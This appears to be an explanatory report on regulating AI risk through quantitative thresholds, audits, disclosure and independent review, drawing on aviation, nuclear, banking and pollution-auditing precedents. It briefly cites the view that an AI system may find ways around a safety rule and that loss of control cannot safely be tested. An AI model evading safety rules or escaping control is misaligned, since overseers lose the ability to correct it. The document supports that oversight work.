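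System dynamics works with totals and averages, which can hide differences that an agent-based model would show. A classic example from sociology, adapted to AI, has 100 companies deciding whether to let AI approve their spending without human review. One does so immediately, another once one company has done it, another once two have, and so on up to 99. Each decision triggers the next, and all 100 companies give up human review. If the second company instead waits for two others, the first company acts and nobody follows. The companies' average willingness barely changes, so a model built on averages would miss the difference.

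An agent-based model could help a regulator see that protecting human review at a few early adopters might matter more than persuading companies in general. The regulator could not use it to work out how likely the full cascade is, because the rules that the simulated companies follow are mostly guesses, like the 0.5% in the newspaper example.

But researchers can check some of the predictions while the harm is still small. If the newspaper model is right, the yearly loss of readers will rise from 5% to 7.5% and then to 11% within three years. If the loss stays at 5%, the feedback is weak or absent, and the town has much more time to respond.

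## Using the results: thresholds, audits and incentives

A risk threshold is a level of expected or probable harm that an AI system must not exceed. To apply one, a regulator has to decide from a wide range of possible losses whether the system complies. That decision depends on how the rule is worded, and it can also depend on who estimated the losses.

### One estimate and six rules

Suppose a team estimates how much damage a new AI system will add next year, allowing both for its own ignorance and for luck. Its median estimate is $200 million, and it is 90% sure that the figure will be between $20 million and $2 billion. Suppose also that the estimate follows a lognormal distribution, in which the damage is as likely to be over ten times the median as under a tenth of it. The spread σ and the average are then:

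σ = ln(10) / 1.645 ≈ 1.40

mean = $200 million × e^(σ²/2) ≈ $533 million

The chance of more than $1 billion in damage is about 12.5%. A regulator who wants to "limit the damage to $1 billion" could mean any of the following.

| Rule | Figure for this system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median damage below $1 billion | $200 million | Pass |
| Average damage below $1 billion | $533 million | Pass |
| At most a 20% chance of more than $1 billion | 12.5% | Pass |
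| At most a 10% chance of more than $1 billion | 12.5% | Fail |
| 95% confidence that damage stays below $1 billion | $2 billion | Fail |
| Average of the worst 5% of outcomes below $1 billion | $4.3 billion | Fail |

Banks apply the last two measures to their investments and call them value at risk and conditional value at risk. Touzet and colleagues consider conditional value at risk much better for extreme losses, because value at risk stays the same however bad the worst 5% of outcomes are.

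A rule about average damage suits harm that a government can pay for out of its budget, since good and bad years even out. A rule about the chance of exceeding the limit makes more sense for damage that a country could not easily recover from. California's SB 53 specifies a size of harm but no probability, so it does not settle which rule a developer has to meet.

Most of the rules also reward overconfidence. If the team kept its median but narrowed its range to between $50 million and $800 million, the chance of more than $1 billion in damage would drop to 2.8%. The same system would then pass every rule except the last.

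### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators expect each type of failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this limit on the accident record, which showed roughly one serious accident per million hours, with about a tenth of those caused by faults in the aircraft's own systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 types of catastrophic failure, and allotted each a hundredth of the total.

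The NRC uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. A fleet of 400 reactors at exactly that level would average one such accident every 25 years.

Nobody can confirm the aviation figure for a new aircraft just by flying it. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 333 years to reach a billion hours. Manufacturers have to calculate the probability instead, and the calculation may be wrong.

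This is a good reason to have fixed design requirements as well, and Touzet and colleagues found such requirements in all five industries they reviewed. An airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. A reactor's emergency cooling must protect the core after a major leak, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. Banks must show that they could survive a severe recession that their supervisor describes. These tests do not use probabilities, so errors in estimating them cannot undermine the tests. But the tests cover only the accidents that someone thought of, so regulators use probabilistic models to look for others.

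The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarine hulls will stay watertight, relies most heavily on fixed requirements. It accepts only evidence that someone can verify, such as test results and records of where the steel came from, so probabilities do not count towards certification. Engineers do use them when new technology lacks such evidence, for example to assess the fire risk from lithium-ion batteries.

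To set a fixed requirement, regulators need a list of credible accidents and a way to prove that a design can cope with them. Touzet and colleagues argue that AI developers can offer neither, because general-purpose systems have too many possible uses to list, a system may find ways around a safety rule, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control to test the safeguards. They therefore call for research into AI systems that can be proved safe.

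Supporters of fixed requirements also argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be reduced to zero. No fixed requirement achieves that. For example, a twin-engine airliner that meets a requirement to be able to climb on one engine can still lose both. A better argument for fixed requirements is that they still give some protection when the probability estimates are wrong.

### Proposed limits for AI

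The thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves rarely include numbers. In their threshold paper, Jackson and colleagues compared the companies' rules for cyberattacks as of January 2026 and found hardly any probabilities. The coding company Magic would act if its model made it ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws or break into critical infrastructure. An early OpenAI framework treated a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing key hacking tasks, but OpenAI later dropped that test without a known explanation. xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but a regulator would also need to know what probability of such a catastrophe xAI would accept.

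*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete system, which came out of a discussion at Oxford among experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. A company would sort each AI system into a tier, such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" or "unacceptable", according to the likelihood and severity of the harm. In the paper's illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, while for minor harm the figures might be 85% and 95%. Each tier would come with safeguards, and a company could not release a system that stayed in the unacceptable tier after applying them.

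Companies would assign a system to a tier before training, based on forecasts of its abilities, and reassess it during training and before and after release. A released system could move up a tier without changing, for example if someone published a new way around its safeguards. Where nobody can estimate probabilities, Caputo and colleagues would use detailed scenarios, and fall back on capability tests only if scenarios don't work either.

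They would also add a safety buffer, so that measurement error does not put a dangerous system in too low a tier. The buffer would be larger in the higher tiers and where measurements are poor. A buffer is sensible, but a regulator should not base its size on the uncertainty range a company reports, because a company that admitted to more uncertainty would then face a stricter limit than an overconfident rival. Wherever past estimates can be checked against events, the size of their errors would be a fairer guide.

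Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to connect the tiers to safeguards. Under a risk budget, the company may choose any safeguards that bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Under the alternative, the regulator prescribes safeguards for each tier. A budget encourages companies to invent cheaper protection, but it gives them no reason to reduce the risk further once they meet the limit. Suppose a system would add $1.2 billion of damage on average, the limit is $1 billion, and a $5 million safeguard would prevent a fifth of the damage. The company would install it, bringing the damage down to $960 million, and stop there, even if another $5 million would prevent a further $100 million of damage. A principle used in aviation would deal with this by requiring manufacturers to keep reducing a risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

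A limit on each system's risk also does not limit the total risk. If ten companies each release a system with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 9.6%. A regulator could set a limit on the total and divide it among companies, as aviation regulators divided theirs among types of failure, but it would have to decide how much to reserve for companies that do not exist yet.

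Even if a company is best placed to estimate a risk, someone else could in principle decide how much of it the public should accept. Caputo and colleagues would leave that decision to governments and public deliberation, because competition pushes companies to cut corners. Surveys could help, as could studies of the risks people already accept in daily life. Touzet and colleagues outline one arrangement in which developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before allowing a release.

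The aviation approach of doing no worse than the past could work for ordinary cybercrime, which has a record of losses. A government could decide, for example, that no AI system may add more than 5% to yearly ransomware damage. It cannot set a limit for loss of control this way, because the past rate is zero. It also cannot yet set limits by weighing harms against benefits. Caputo and colleagues think benefits should count eventually, but they consider benefits even harder to measure than risks.

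### What banks did with their own risk models

Bank regulators have already tried letting companies supply the risk estimates that determine how strictly the rules treat them. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses when borrowers default. Traditionally, an unsecured loan to a company required the same share of capital however risky the company was. Basel II, an international standard that Germany adopted in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

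*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies 1,603 German banks, including 45 large ones that chose to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, over several years. During that time, these 45 banks had to report estimates for all their company loans, but only some of the estimates affected their capital. Many companies borrow from more than one bank, so Behn and colleagues could compare two banks' estimates for the same company in the same year when only one of the banks gained from a low estimate.

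The estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital requirements, which reduced the requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%. The table compares all the loans these 45 banks made to companies, using figures from 2008 to 2012.

| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, depending on the year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
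| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks charged more for the loans that their models rated as safer, which suggests that they knew the real risk was higher. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The models underestimated risk most where banks had most to gain, for example at banks that were short of capital.

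Behn and colleagues do not think this was outright fraud, because banks generally did not lower their estimates for existing loans when those loans came under the new rules. But by 2010, the underestimate was about one percentage point larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for hitting a target based on it. For instance, banks may have put less effort into recording bad impressions of borrowers, which supervisors could not check.

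Supervisors had examined these models. Each bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and had to validate it every year. The approved models ranked borrowers by default risk even better than the others did, but they underestimated how many would default. A supervisor who checked only the ranking would have missed that error.

The study covers one country in the years around a financial crisis, but Behn and colleagues cite three papers that found similar results in other settings. AI developers would have more room to choose convenient figures than the banks did. A bank finds out within a year how many of its borrowers defaulted, while a developer's estimate of a catastrophe may never be checked against what happens. Small biases would also compound. If a developer set each of the four factors in SaferAI's equation 25% too low, it would estimate about $790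 million of damage a year from a system that would really cause $2.5 billion.

One remedy is to let the company choose fewer of the numbers. Later Basel rules limit how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own model. For AI, a government body could supply the figures that don't depend on the particular system, such as the number of criminal gangs and the cost of an attack. Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments are better placed than companies to study malicious groups. The developer would supply only its test results and evidence about its safeguards. This would make different companies' estimates easier to compare, but any mistake in the official figures would affect all of them.

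The banking evidence also supports requiring a few essential safeguards, since a company cannot avoid them by lowering its risk estimate. Caputo and colleagues give the example of strong protection against theft of a model's weights, the stored values needed to run a copy of it.

### Who checks the estimate

An outside audit may achieve little if the company chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher.

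The researchers then tested a different system in a two-year experiment. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, it involved 473 plants, 233 of them under the new rules. Each of those 233 plants was randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies repeated some measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. Auditors reported more truthfully, far fewer plants falsely passed, and the plants polluted less. Most of the changes were introduced at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

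Reviews of AI companies are still closer to Gujarat's old system. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in 2026, for example, Anthropic could have vetoed the review. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues list random assignment of evaluators as a research priority. They also recommend that no organisation both advise and audit the same developer. The developer would build the basic risk model, since it knows the system best, and outside evaluators would use their own information to challenge or extend that model.

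The main drawback is that few people are qualified. Participants at Jackson's workshop said that experts in both AI and a field such as biological weapons are rare. If a country had ten suitable organisations and a developer had hired six of them as advisers, only four could audit that developer. Repeating the measurements would also be harder than in Gujarat, where an inspector could measure the smoke from a chimney again. Nobody can measure a 0.3% chance of an epidemic, but inspectors could rerun the tests of the AI model and put the same questions to a new panel of experts. If the new answers were consistently higher than the original ones, the inspectors would have good reason to suspect bias.

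The regulator may also be biased. In *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) studied what happened when a European supervisor took over some banks from local ones. Banks under the European supervisor had to hold more capital for lending to the same company than banks under local supervisors did. The local supervisors had been more lenient with larger banks. A state or country whose economy depends on a large AI developer might be lenient with it too, which is an argument for having at least some supervision at a higher level.

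### Disclosure and protection for people who report problems

A detailed risk model could help an attacker, because it shows which steps are most likely to work. Most participants who discussed this in Jackson's workshop favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general findings and only trusted bodies see the sensitive details. Some thought the structure of a model would often be more useful to share than its numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

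For ransomware, the public version might show that gangs break in, gain administrator rights and spread, while the confidential version gives the success rate for each method. But German banks' errors were in the numbers, and a developer could likewise publish a reasonable diagram while underestimating every value in it. The public version should therefore include any figure that would not help an attacker, such as the number of gangs or the cost of recovery, along with its source. Vetted auditors would need the rest.

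Companies also have legal reasons to keep quiet. If a developer reports a way to misuse its system before fixing the problem, and someone then uses that method, victims could cite the report in court. Jackson and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, a legal protection for people and companies that report such risks in good faith. But if the protection were too broad, a developer could release a dangerous system and escape responsibility by reporting the danger. The law could avoid this by protecting the report but not the decision to release the system.

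Aviation offers a precedent for encouraging people to report safety problems. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident on that approach. Their airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached pilots at other airlines. The aviation regulator then set up a national reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, although the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

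Workshop participants wanted a similar independent body for AI. The reports it received could reveal attack routes that modellers had missed. They would be much less useful for estimating how often incidents happen, because reporting is voluntary. A rise from 50 reports to 100 might mean twice as many incidents, or just that more people had heard of the scheme.

### A body to compare the models

Even with honest developers and good auditors, a government could receive several risk models that disagree. Participants at the workshop saw the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a possible precedent. It assesses results from climate models built by many independent groups and gives governments a common account of the results.

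It also works by consensus, which leaves it open to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. Jackson and colleagues say its reports have historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. An AI panel would face similar pressure from governments that want to win a technological race and from companies with products to sell. A smaller panel of specialists could work faster and might resist that pressure better, but companies and governments might not trust it enough to share their data.

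The IPCC takes several years to produce each full assessment, and an AI panel that had to agree on a single figure would probably publish it too late. The panel could instead publish every risk model's estimate on a common scale, explain the assumptions behind the differences, and leave the regulator to apply its limit. If three models put the chance of more than $1 billion in damage at 2%, 6% and 15%, a regulator with a 10% limit would see that its decision depends on the third model. The regulator could then ask for evidence on the assumption that separates that model from the others, and delay the release until it had an answer.
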